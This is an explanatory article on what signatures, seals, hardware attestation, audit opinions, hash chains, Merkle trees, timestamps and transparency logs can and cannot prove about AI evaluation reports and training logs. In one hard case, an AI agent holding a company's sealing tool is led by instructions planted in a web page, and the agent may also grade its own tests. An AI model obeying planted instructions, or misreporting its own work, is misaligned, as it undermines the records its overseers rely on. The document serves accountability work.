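# Who or what should vouch for AI evaluation reports and training-run logs

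## Evaluation reports, training logs and what a digital signature shows

An evaluation report states which AI model was tested, who tested it, how, and with what results. A training log records a training run, the long computation in which a developer fits a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to a body of data. The log contains the order of the data, the settings, the code version, copies of the weights saved along the way and measurements of the run's progress. Both records are computer files, and anyone who holds them can edit them. People outside the company that built the model can rarely repeat the test or the training themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe the files. Digital signatures are the usual technical aid for making that decision, but they help less than the word "signature" suggests.

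### What the records hold and who uses them

*Understand how the results of your model evaluation job are saved*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows a sample results file in plain text. The entry contains a prompt (summarise a news item about a flooded coal mine), a reference answer, a model identifier, the model's full response and an accuracy score of about 0.319. When people do the grading, the file also records each worker's ID and the time they spent in seconds. A fuller report also includes transcripts, which record the inputs, outputs and tool calls of a single model run step by step, along with the model's reasoning if the tester kept it.

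A score also depends on how the tester produced it. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), a benchmark of software pipelines built on language models, records the command arguments, timestamps, software package versions, state of the code and fingerprints of the configuration for its main runs. A training log needs much the same information, plus the data order and the saved weights. Many published evaluations disclose far less. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve papers on five items of disclosure and found a mean of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for older, classical benchmarks. The audit is a small pilot, so the figures are rough, but it is easy to check its finding that no agent benchmark fully specified its harness, the software that sets a model its tasks and collects the answers. The main reason was that the papers cited labels in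 a code repository, and the repository's owner can later move those labels to different code.

Developers test their own models, and outside evaluators and government institutes test them too, sometimes jointly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for presenting results, labels each score as first-party, third-party or collaborative and flags those that only the developer has reported. Policymakers, researchers and enterprises rely on these scores, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Fewer people see training logs, because the developer usually writes them on machines it controls and has little reason to show them to anyone.

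### One changed digit

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the hash with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer publishes.

An example with small numbers shows how a signature works. Suppose the whole report is the score 0.319, written as 319, and the hash is the remainder after division by 51. Six times 51 is 306, so the hash is 13. The signer's private key is 11. To sign, she raises 13 to the 11th power, divides by 51 and keeps the remainder, which is 4. She publishes the report with the signature 4. Her public key is 3, used with the same divisor, 51. A reader cubes the signature to get 64, divides by 51 and gets a remainder of 13. The reader then hashes the report as it arrived and also gets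 13, so the check passes.

If someone changes 0.319 to 0.819 and leaves the signature alone, the check fails, because dividing 819 by 51 leaves a remainder of 3 and the signature still gives 13. To pass the check, a forger would need the signature for a hash of 3, which is 24, but computing it takes the private key.

Both the keys and the hash in this toy example can be broken. The keys fit together because 51 is 3 × 17, and 3 × 11 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (17 − 1), or 32. Anyone who can factor 51 can work out the private key. Real keys for this scheme, which is called RSA and dates from the 1970s, use numbers far too large to factor. The hash fails because 370 also leaves a remainder of 13, so a change from 0.319 to 0.370 would go undetected. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two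 files with the same output.

*AI Attestation Receipts* (Chueayen, 2026) combines SHA-256 with a newer signature scheme, Ed25519. It is an individual proposal to the internet's standards body, not a standard. The draft adds two precautions. The signer first puts the record into one fixed layout, because a stray space would change the hash just as an altered score would. The reader also obtains the public key separately from the report. If they came together, a forger could replace the report, signature and key, and everything would still match.

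### Origin, integrity, completeness and truth

A reader can ask four things about any such record: where it came from (origin), whether it has changed since signing (integrity), whether anything relevant is missing (completeness), and whether its contents are correct (truth). A signature can help establish only origin and integrity, and only under certain conditions.

As evidence of origin, a valid signature shows that somebody used a particular private key. It takes further evidence to show that the key belongs to the named party and had not been stolen. For example, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that chip makers publish certificates confirming which public keys belong to their chips. The commitment a signer makes by signing is a separate matter, and differs between a company's seal and an auditor's opinion.

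A digital signature protects a file's integrity only once the file is signed. If an employee changes 0.319 to 0.819 before the company signs, the check still passes. The security firm HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went unnoticed for months partly because they carried a valid certificate.

A hash without a signature can still reveal a change if the reader trusts the recorded value. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a check on 31 July 2026 in which the study's data sources were downloaded again and compared with the hashes on file. Fifteen matched. Two others had only documentary evidence of provenance, and the paper marks them as such. The matches show that those fifteen sources had not changed, but not that their contents were correct in the first place.

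A valid signature can mislead readers most easily when a report omits results. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and co-workers that one leading laboratory tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. Had the laboratory signed that model's score, the signature would have been valid and the score correct, but readers still would not have known about the other 26 variants. Finding omitted runs takes different tools, which are described later.

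An evaluation report can give a false picture even when the tester reports everything. If the test questions were in a model's training data, a correctly computed score overstates what the model can do. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models, and a further result that the overstatement grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

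*Position* (2026), a paper calling for common documentation formats in AI governance, accepts that developers may disclose selectively or choose unrepresentative tests. It proposes hashing and signing the key fields of a report (model version, data fingerprints and metrics). Auditors could then issue statements that refer to the same hashes, which would allow cross-checking without fully repeating the evaluation. This is useful, but two signatures over the same hash show only that both parties are referring to the same file. How much the auditor's signature supports the truth of the report depends on what the auditor did before signing, and an auditor who only read the file adds very little.

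### Identifying the tested model

Even the model's name in an evaluation report needs checking. Where a tester can download the weights, a hash of the weight files identifies which weights the report covers. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, so users can confirm that the files came from NVIDIA and that nobody has altered them. But testers reach most leading commercial models by sending prompts to a hosted service, so they have no weight files to hash.

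Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what a model's public name covers at such a service: the weights, standing instructions to the model, retrieval systems, filters against misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The provider can change any of these and keep the name.

In their definition, *i* is an identifier, such as a model name, and *r* is the process that leads from it to an actual configuration. People will use a safety claim in a context *C*, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users. The identifier is stable over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. The claim is "bound" if its identifier is stable over *C* and leads to a configuration, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may be right about the system somebody tested, but no later reader can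 recover which system that was.

Two episodes illustrate the problem. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held. In December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's Grok model could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States acted, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced the images and which later replaced it.

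Some providers return extra data that might fill the gap. OpenAI includes a system_fingerprint field with each answer from one of its older interfaces, which is meant to identify the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, with the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

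| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, dated 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o, dated 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o, dated 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o, no date | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1, dated 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1, no date | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names are supposed to be fixed snapshots, but even the one that varied least returned 37 different fingerprints. Different names also shared fingerprints. Plain gpt-4o and its August 2024 snapshot had 121 in common, which made up 88.3% of the plain name's fingerprints and 94.0% of the snapshot's. Plain gpt-4.1 and its April 2025 snapshot had 156 in common, or 70.0% and 95.7%. This overlap is not suspicious, because OpenAI documents that the plain gpt-4o name points to the August snapshot. But a reader cannot tell from a shared fingerprint which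 of the two names the tester called.

The study's results show that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a fixed reference in a report. They do not prove that OpenAI kept swapping models, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field covers, and a new fingerprint may reflect a different server or software release running identical weights. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

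Outsiders can instead try to recognise a model by its behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis review one such method, LLMmap, which distinguishes 42 model versions with eight prompts and more than 95% accuracy. But telling one model from another is easier than noticing that a single model has drifted, and a provider who learns the test prompts can tune a changed system to answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts public, so that anyone can repeat the check, and rotating a secret set. If the answers to the public prompts stay steady while the answers to the secret ones shift, the provider may have adapted to the test. The result is still only a probability, so they turn to signatures from the serving hardware when proof is needed and the provider has a motive to conceal changes. Those signatures require the provider's cooperation.

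Until something of that kind is in place, a careful report can at least separate what its writer knows from what the service stated. For example, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a study of models that grade other models, records source versions and file hashes where it has them, and adds that these do not prove which weights a remote service used. A signature on a report that names "gpt-4o" lets readers detect changes to that name, but it does not establish which system the name referred to. This may later become impossible to test, since OpenAI plans to retire three of the four dated snapshots in the fingerprint study on 14 January 2027.

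### What vendors do now

Cloud companies sell evaluation as a service, and their result files would be an obvious place for signatures. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI models in use, examined the services of AWS, OpenAI and Google using documentation dated 22 May 2026. None of them signed evaluation results. Ansari writes that trust in such a report depends on the report being honest and complete.

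Ansari rates ordinary reporting as deployable today and cryptographically attestable results as needing research, which on the survey's scale means roughly five to ten years. That estimate makes sense for proving that a stated model produced the stated score on a stated test, but a plain signature on the results file is much simpler and needs no research. Google and Anthropic already sign pieces of their models' reasoning so that their servers can check those pieces when a customer sends them back. The lack of signed results therefore seems to come more from a product decision than from a technical obstacle.

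There is no evidence of a change since May, but the available evidence is inconclusive for Google and AWS. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, from July 2026, describes a service that keeps each experiment's files in cloud storage. AWS's *Review model evaluation job reports and metrics in Amazon Bedrock* describes results that customers can view on screen or download from their own storage. Neither description shows whether the files are signed, but the AWS sample with the coal-mine summary has no field for a signature. A customer could change its 0.319 to 0.819 in a text editor, and nothing in the file would reveal the change.

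Most newer projects have not closed the gap either. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, currently produces unsigned files that any party in the chain could edit, with hashing and signing planned. In the pilot that Google announced in August 2026, outside evaluators tested a Gemini model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The hardware signed a hash of the software it had loaded, but Trask and colleagues describe no signature on the scores.

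OpenAI's Evals service was read-only by mid-November 2026 and due to shut down on the 30th. OpenAI (2026) recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that they run themselves. Whoever runs the test will then also hold the results file, and any signature on it will have to be their own.

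## Signature, seal, hardware attestation and audit opinion

Customers who run Promptfoo themselves can sign their own results file, but a signature on it could mean several things. An employee might sign to state that she ran the test, or her company might sign to confirm that the file is its own. If the test ran on suitable hardware, the chip could sign a statement about the software it loaded. An outside auditor could sign an opinion on whether the scores are right. All four signatures can use the same mathematics, so a reader's software may show the same green tick for each.

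| Kind of vouching | Who makes the statement | What the statement is | Who answers if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's signature | A human being | Whatever the text above the signature states | That person |
| Organisational seal | A company or public body | This file came from us and has not changed | The organisation |
| Hardware attestation | A chip, using its own key | This machine loaded software with this hash | Nobody by default; the chip's maker vouches only for the chip |
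| Audit opinion | A professional, usually on behalf of a firm | In my judgement, this record has no serious errors | The professional and the firm |

### A person's signature and an organisation's seal

European law distinguishes signatures from seals most clearly. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature, and only a legal person (such as a company) can create an electronic seal. The regulation defines a seal as something meant to ensure a file's origin and integrity, and a signature simply as what somebody uses "to sign". A signature can therefore carry any commitment that the person puts into words, from a contract to a test result.

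Signatures and seals both come in three grades. The basic grade covers almost any data that a signer attaches to a file to sign or seal it. An advanced signature must identify the signer, reveal any later change to the file, and come from a key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. An advanced seal has nearly identical conditions, but the key need only be under the organisation's control, not its sole control. This makes sense because many employees and machines may act for one company. The qualified grade adds a certified signing device and a certificate from a provider that a supervisory body has approved.

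A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct. Courts may not reject lower-grade signatures and seals merely because they are electronic or not qualified.

A qualified seal creates a legal presumption that the developer issued the report and that nobody has altered it since, but the presumption doesn't cover the contents. If the sealed report gives a score of 0.319, a critic can claim that the true score is 0.219 without having to rebut the presumption.

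The consequences of signing a false statement depend mostly on national law. The recitals (introductory notes) of the European Union's regulation on electronic signatures leave the signatures' legal effect to member states, except that a qualified electronic signature has the same effect as a handwritten one. An engineer who signs "I ran this test and the score was 0.319" is accountable for that statement under her country's law and the terms of her job.

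The difference between a named human's signature and a company's seal is also smaller than it looks. A personal certificate may carry a pseudonym, and a provider that issues a certificate for a qualified seal must be able to identify the human who represented the company if a national court or authority needs to know. Where a transaction requires a company's qualified seal, the qualified signature of its authorised representative is equally acceptable, but no recital makes a seal acceptable where the rules require a person's signature.

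### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a machine reports on its own condition and someone else decides whether to trust the report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The document represents the consensus of the IETF community, but it is informational, not a standard.

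In an AI evaluation, the server that runs the tests is the "attester". It produces "evidence", a set of claims about itself, such as the hash of the test harness it loaded. A "verifier" checks that evidence against known good values, following its owner's policy, and issues an "attestation result". The "relying party", perhaps a regulator or a customer, applies its own policy to decide what to do with the result.

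An "endorser," typically the manufacturer, also has to vouch for the chip, because a forger could write a convincing set of claims on an ordinary computer. As the machine starts up, each component measures the next one before it runs. Permanent code on the chip measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core. Nothing measures the permanent code, so the verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for it.

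Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the verifier's result. In the passport model, the server obtains the result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. This suits a published evaluation report with thousands of readers, since the result can be distributed with the file. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, who passes it to a verifier. This suits a sceptical reader who wants to choose the verifier.

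That choice matters because one organisation can fill several roles. A developer could own the server, supply the known good values, write the policy and run the verifier. The chip's maker would then be the only outside party involved, and it would have vouched only for the chip.

RFC 9334 opens with the idea of a system in a good state, "for some value of 'good'", and the policy defines what counts as good. If the policy accepts a badly designed test harness, the attestation will succeed and every statement in it will be true. The RFC's roles are technical, with no rule about who must compensate a reader who relied on the result. A customer might have a claim against the chip's maker over a faulty chip, or against the operator under a contract, but the attestation creates neither claim.

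### Audit opinion

An audit opinion is a judgement that the auditor reaches under professional rules. The main international standard for anything other than past financial figures is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers "assurance engagements", in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to state a conclusion that will raise other people's confidence in some information.

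The standard separates three things that people easily confuse when discussing AI scores. The underlying subject matter is what is being measured, such as a model's ability to summarise news. The criteria are what it is measured against, here the scoring rules. The subject matter information is the result, such as an accuracy of 0.319. The practitioner gives a conclusion on whether that result is free from material misstatement, meaning errors serious enough to matter to its readers.

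A practitioner can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as "we found the score to be fairly stated". For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports whether she found anything that makes her believe the information is materially wrong. This supports a weaker conclusion, such as "we found no sign that the score is misstated".

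The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so an audit opinion, unlike a signature, seal or hardware attestation, can cover what a report leaves out. In the Chatbot Arena case, if the audit criteria had required disclosure of every variant, an auditor would have had to treat the omission of the 26 unpublished ones as a misstatement.

The auditor must also decide whether the criteria are suitable. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' national edition of the same standard, requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. Many AI benchmarks would have difficulty meeting these requirements. None of the agent benchmarks in the twelve-paper pilot audit fully specified its harness, so an auditor might have to turn down the work before looking at any scores.

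An identifiable person, the "engagement partner", shares responsibility with the firm for the quality of the work and for the report the firm issues. The partner needs training in auditing and enough knowledge of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion, so an accountant who cannot follow a model's transcript should not lead an audit of it. Non-accountants may also use the standard if they work under ethics and quality rules at least as demanding as those for accountants.

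ISSA 5000 will replace ISAE 3000 for assurance on sustainability information from 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). The change affects AI evaluation reports only if they form part of a sustainability report.

### Two meanings of "attest"

In computing, the attester is the machine whose trustworthiness is in doubt. It takes measurements and reports them for others to judge. In auditing, the person who attests judges measurements taken by somebody else, which the IAASB calls an "attestation engagement". If the auditor takes the measurements herself, the work is a "direct engagement".

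The auditor's closest counterpart in RFC 9334 is the verifier. The match is loose because a verifier applies a policy set beforehand, while an auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough and when to look further.

Suppose a hospital is buying a diagnostic model, and its contract requires "independently attested" test results. The vendor supplies a hardware attestation, which proves that a genuine chip loaded a test harness with a particular hash. The harness has a bug that counts blank answers as correct, but the attestation is still valid because the chip measured the faulty harness accurately. The vendor can therefore argue that it has met the contract. The hospital believes that a professional has examined the results, but none has, and nobody has accepted responsibility for the score.

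The hospital's IT department could also make the opposite mistake and treat an audit opinion as a measurement of the files. The auditor examined a sample of transcripts and concluded, with a small accepted risk of being wrong, that the reported accuracy contains no serious error. Unless the opinion includes hashes, it does not show that the results file on the hospital's server is the one the auditor read, or that the installed model is the one that was tested. If the vendor updates the model next month, the auditor's letter will stay the same, but an attestation that covered the model's weights could reveal the change.

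The hospital could avoid both problems by leaving the word out of its contract and asking for a chip's signed measurement of the harness and weights, an auditor's opinion on the accuracy figure, or both.

### Signed receipts for AI decisions

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 show how narrow a well-written claim can be. Both are by individual authors and are not standards. Each carries an IETF notice that it is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress.

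Chueayen's draft, whose hashing and signing method appeared earlier, defines a receipt for a decision by the issuer's system about a request to a language model. The receipt records whether the system let the request through, blocked it, or stopped it because it detected a runaway loop. It contains a hash of the request but nothing about the model's answer.

Chueayen states that the format does not establish that a decision was correct, safe, lawful or free of model error. A valid receipt proves that whoever holds the key signed the listed fields. It does not prove when they signed, because the issuer picks the timestamp. It also does not prove that the named model ran or that the issuer kept a receipt for every decision. One signed field holds the issuer's estimate, in euros, of the money saved by blocking a request, but Chueayen forbids verifiers to treat the estimate as proof of any saving.

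The receipt is closest to an organisational seal. Although the draft's title contains the word "attestation", the receipt involves neither a hardware measurement nor a professional's judgement.

The second draft, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), is closer to hardware attestation. In its scheme, software inside a trusted execution environment signs a receipt for a single answer from a model. The receipt contains hashes of the model, the request and the response, and a hash that links it to the hardware's attestation. Tsyrulnikov uses RFC 9334's terms to class the receipt as "Attester-signed Evidence, not an appraisal verdict". A verifier still has to check the hardware's attestation before concluding that the receipt came from a protected machine.

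Large gaps remain even after that check. The hashes identify a request and a response, but they do not prove that the model produced that response to that request. The hardware's attestation usually dates from when the software started, which may be long before the request arrived. This version also covers only the main processor, not the graphics chips that do most of the computation for large models, and Tsyrulnikov forbids anyone to present a receipt as evidence about those chips. Readers could easily miss these limits when a receipt passes every check, so it helps that both authors wrote them into the format's rules.

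### Three hard cases

A build server is a machine that assembles software and runs tests on a schedule. Suppose one runs an evaluation at three each morning, writes the report and signs it with an engineer's private key while she is asleep. The signature check passes, and the certificate gives her name.

The signature is better evidence that the company's system produced the file than that the engineer vouches for it. An advanced signature needs a key under her sole control, but any colleague who can edit the job can put her name to a report she has never seen. The server could also go on signing after she has left the company. It is still arguably her signature, because she may have set up the job herself and the eIDAS definitions do not require a signatory to read each file.

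A seal fits this case much better. The European Union notes in its recitals that companies can use seals to authenticate software code and servers, and a seal requires only that the company control the key. The company could give the server a seal and keep the engineer's signature for reports she has read.

A company may give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) a tool that applies the company's seal. The agent is not a natural or legal person, so under eIDAS it cannot create a signature or seal of its own, and the seal remains the company's. If the seal is qualified, eIDAS presumes that the sealed file is intact and came from the company, with no exception for files selected by software. The company would probably have to prove that the report was not its own.

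The company could argue that it had lost control of the key, for instance because an attacker had planted instructions in a web page that the agent read. That might be true, but the argument would cast doubt on everything else the agent had sealed. A court could also ask who was behind the certificate. That would be the person who represented the company when it obtained the certificate, and that person may never have heard of the agent.

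With such a seal, the company therefore vouches only that it issued the file, not that anyone there read it. If a human did review the report, the company can say so in the sealed text, ideally with the reviewer's own signature. It is also a problem if the agent ran or graded the test, because the company is then sealing the agent's account of its own work.

An evaluator who has not seen the transcripts may be able to sign "The developer gave us these scores and we have summarised them" truthfully, but "In our opinion the scores are free from material misstatement" requires evidence, and the transcripts are the obvious source.

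The person who signs does not have to read every transcript. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the rules, an engagement partner can rely on her team if she reviews the documentation of their work by the date of the report. She can also use another practitioner's work after checking that it is adequate for her purposes. An evaluator with no transcripts might rerun part of the test. If her other checks cannot provide enough evidence for reasonable assurance, she may also need to test the developer's controls over how it records results.

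If the developer refuses access from the start, and the evaluator expects this to prevent her from reaching a conclusion, she must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to. If the problem emerges later, she may have to qualify her conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. These rules still apply if she chooses limited assurance. If the developer's summary gives a score of 0.319 and another file gives 0.819, she must keep investigating until she can explain the difference.

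The evaluator can still sign something useful without the transcripts, such as a statement that she compared the published table with the developer's summary file, found no differences and did not see the transcripts. Accountants call this "agreed-upon procedures", and the IAASB does not count it as assurance. She is responsible for the accuracy of the comparison, but the developer is still the only party vouching for the scores.

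## How changes and omissions in a record can be detected

An evaluator who compares a published table with the developer's summary file cannot tell whether someone recently edited the file or left some runs out of it. A signature on the file does not settle either question. The evaluator needs tamper evidence, which means that later changes to a record can be detected, though not prevented. This is usually done by linking the entries so that changing one affects the rest, and having someone outside the developer's control keep a small piece of the result.

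### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it. If *d*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, H is a hash function and ‖ means "followed by", the formula is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ)

where *h*₀ is an agreed starting value, such as zero. The latest *h* is the head of the chain, and it depends on every entry so far.

The toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 51, shows the effect. Suppose a tester logs three scores, 0.319, 0.402 and 0.287, as 319, 402 and 287. She starts from 00, hashes 00319 and gets 13. She then puts each result in front of the next score, so she hashes 13402 to get 40 and 40287 to get 48. If someone later changes the first score to 0.819, the three values become 3, 36 and 26. Deleting the middle score instead makes the final value 27, and swapping the last two scores makes it 15. Anyone who wrote down the original 48 can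 detect any of these changes.

Anyone who did not write down the original head will notice nothing, because a forger can recompute the whole chain and present 26 as its head. Halo-record, a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that keeps a hash-chained log of an AI agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals, has the same weakness. Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that an operator who holds the only copy can delete an embarrassing day's records, rebuild the chain and hand over a file that passes every check. Kuan's remedy is a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the head of the chain. Kuan has a commercial interest in this remedy because he intends to fund the project by selling a witness service, but the toy example supports his case for a witness.

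A training log can chain the hashes of saved weights in the same way, but the chain alone does not prove what happened in the training run.

### Merkle trees

Hash chains take a lot of work to check. To confirm that the first entry in a chain of 1,048,576 is still there, a reader has to process all the later ones. Even if the chain covers only a 32-byte hash of each entry, the reader needs about 34 megabytes of data.

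A Merkle tree shortens the check. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers every entry. An inclusion proof is the list of hashes a reader needs to compute the root from one entry.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example of a log with seven entries. The proof for the fourth entry contains three hashes, which cover the third entry, the first two entries and the last three. The reader hashes the fourth entry and combines the result with each of these hashes in that order. If the final result equals the root, the fourth entry is in the log. The reader can check this without seeing the other entries.

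In a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the reader reaches the root the same way, in 20 steps, because each step doubles the number of entries covered.

| Step | Entries covered by the hash from the proof | Entries covered after combining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| … | … | … |
| 19 | 262,144 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |

The proof therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash.

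An inclusion proof applies to only one root, and a log's root changes as the log grows. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed a tree whose operator can also prove that a newer version contains everything in an older one. In the seven-entry example, suppose a reader kept the root from when the log had four entries. The operator sends her one hash, covering entries five to seven. If she combines it with her old root and gets the new root, the first four entries have not changed. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, this "consistency proof" needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

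Crosby and Wallach report that their prototype needed 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp is an outside service's signed statement that a particular hash existed at a particular time. The idea goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which compares it to a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages that a notary stamps regularly. In the digital version, the client sends the service only a document's hash. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. A developer could timestamp a confidential evaluation report this way without showing it to anyone.

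The service might still put a false date on a friend's document, so Haber and Stornetta propose two defences. In the first, the service numbers its certificates and includes data from each one in the next. It also gives each client the identity of the next client, so that a sceptic can ask that person for the next certificate. To back-date a report to March, the service would have to work the report's hash into certificates that other clients have held since March. The remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that the sceptic gives up before reaching the end.

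Publishing the latest hash in the chain, for example in a newspaper, makes it much harder to alter the record undetected, because a forger can't change the copies that thousands of people already have. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with the current hash circled in a copy of the *New York Times*.

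Haber and Stornetta's other defence needs no central service. A repeatable but random-looking calculation on the document's hash selects *k* other users, who must sign the hash and the time. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction *ε* of users is dishonest, finding one takes about *ε*⁻ᵏ attempts on average. With half the users dishonest and 40 signers, that is 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion attempts. Even if 90% of users were dishonest, about 263 signers would give the same protection. However, the system has to reach all the selected signers whenever anyone wants a timestamp.

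Neither defence shows when a test took place. A developer could run a test in March, keep quiet, and have the report stamped in June. The stamp would be correct, because it shows only that the report existed by June. Haber and Stornetta advise treating a timestamp, in general, only as evidence that nobody has back-dated the document.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public, append-only list whose operator cannot remove or change entries without being detected. The best-known design is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that tell a web browser which public key belongs to which site. A certificate authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a valid-looking certificate to an impostor.

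Under the design by Laurie and colleagues, the authority submits each certificate to a log. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period. The log also regularly publishes the tree's signed root. Monitors download the new entries, check that they produce that root and look for certificates that should not exist. Browsers are eventually meant to reject any certificate that is not in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

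The log records certificates without checking that they are genuine, so detection depends on domain owners, who know which certificates they ordered and can spot an extra one. Evaluation reports have no obvious equivalent of the domain owner. Outsiders do not know how many tests a developer ran, so they cannot tell if one is missing from the log.

Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency is an experimental IETF protocol, not a standard. A more general design has gone further. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to signed statements about any product. The architecture is called SCITT, after the IETF working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust.

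For an AI evaluation, the developer or the evaluator would sign the report and send it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature, applies its published admission policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline. If the report is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can register a hash instead. The architecture's examples come from software but are close to this use. Birkholz and colleagues list the falsification of test results among the threats to a software supply chain, and audit reports among the statements people may want to register.

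The IETF published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, which is the entry level of its standards track. The document on how programs communicate with a transparency service is still with the RFC Editor for final editing, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* status page. The IETF's steering group is still reviewing a receipt format for CCF, one type of log, and has scheduled a discussion for 17 December 2026. Developers could therefore build a SCITT service for evaluation reports now, but parts of the interface might change.

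### Conflicting copies and independent witnesses

Suppose the fifth entry in a log is a failed safety test. The operator could keep two versions of the log, one with the failure for the regulator and one with a harmless fifth entry for customers. Both versions would have properly signed roots and pass every inclusion and consistency proof against their own earlier roots. Specialists call showing different versions of a log to different people equivocation.

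Readers can check whether the operator has shown them different versions of the log by comparing the signed roots they received. Two roots for the same number of entries should be identical, and if they differ, the operator's signatures prove the deception. If the roots cover different numbers of entries, readers can demand a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce if the versions conflict.

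Laurie and colleagues call this exchange of roots "gossip" but don't define how it would work. They accept that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until such a mechanism exists. Crosby and Wallach argue that, for it to work, people who add entries must pass the resulting signed root to auditors at once, some auditor must check every root, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. They also argue that a log is by definition not tamper-evident if its operator knows nobody will check an entry. By that standard, a public log of evaluation reports that nobody monitors would not be tamper-evident, however good its cryptography.

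A witness has little work to do. It needs the latest signed root, the number of entries and a consistency proof from its previous visit, which together come to about a kilobyte for a log of a million entries. It does not need to read any reports, so a university, a regulator or even a rival company could act as a witness without seeing confidential results. The developer could not usefully act as its own witness because, as Zorz notes, a witness that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer.

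A log can also hold evidence of what another log contained. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes machines that regularly record the heads of each other's chains. If two AI companies did this, neither could rewrite its history without contradicting an entry in the other's log. An issuer under SCITT can get a similar benefit by registering a report with several services and attaching all the receipts, since a forger would then need every service to cooperate.

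### Forward security

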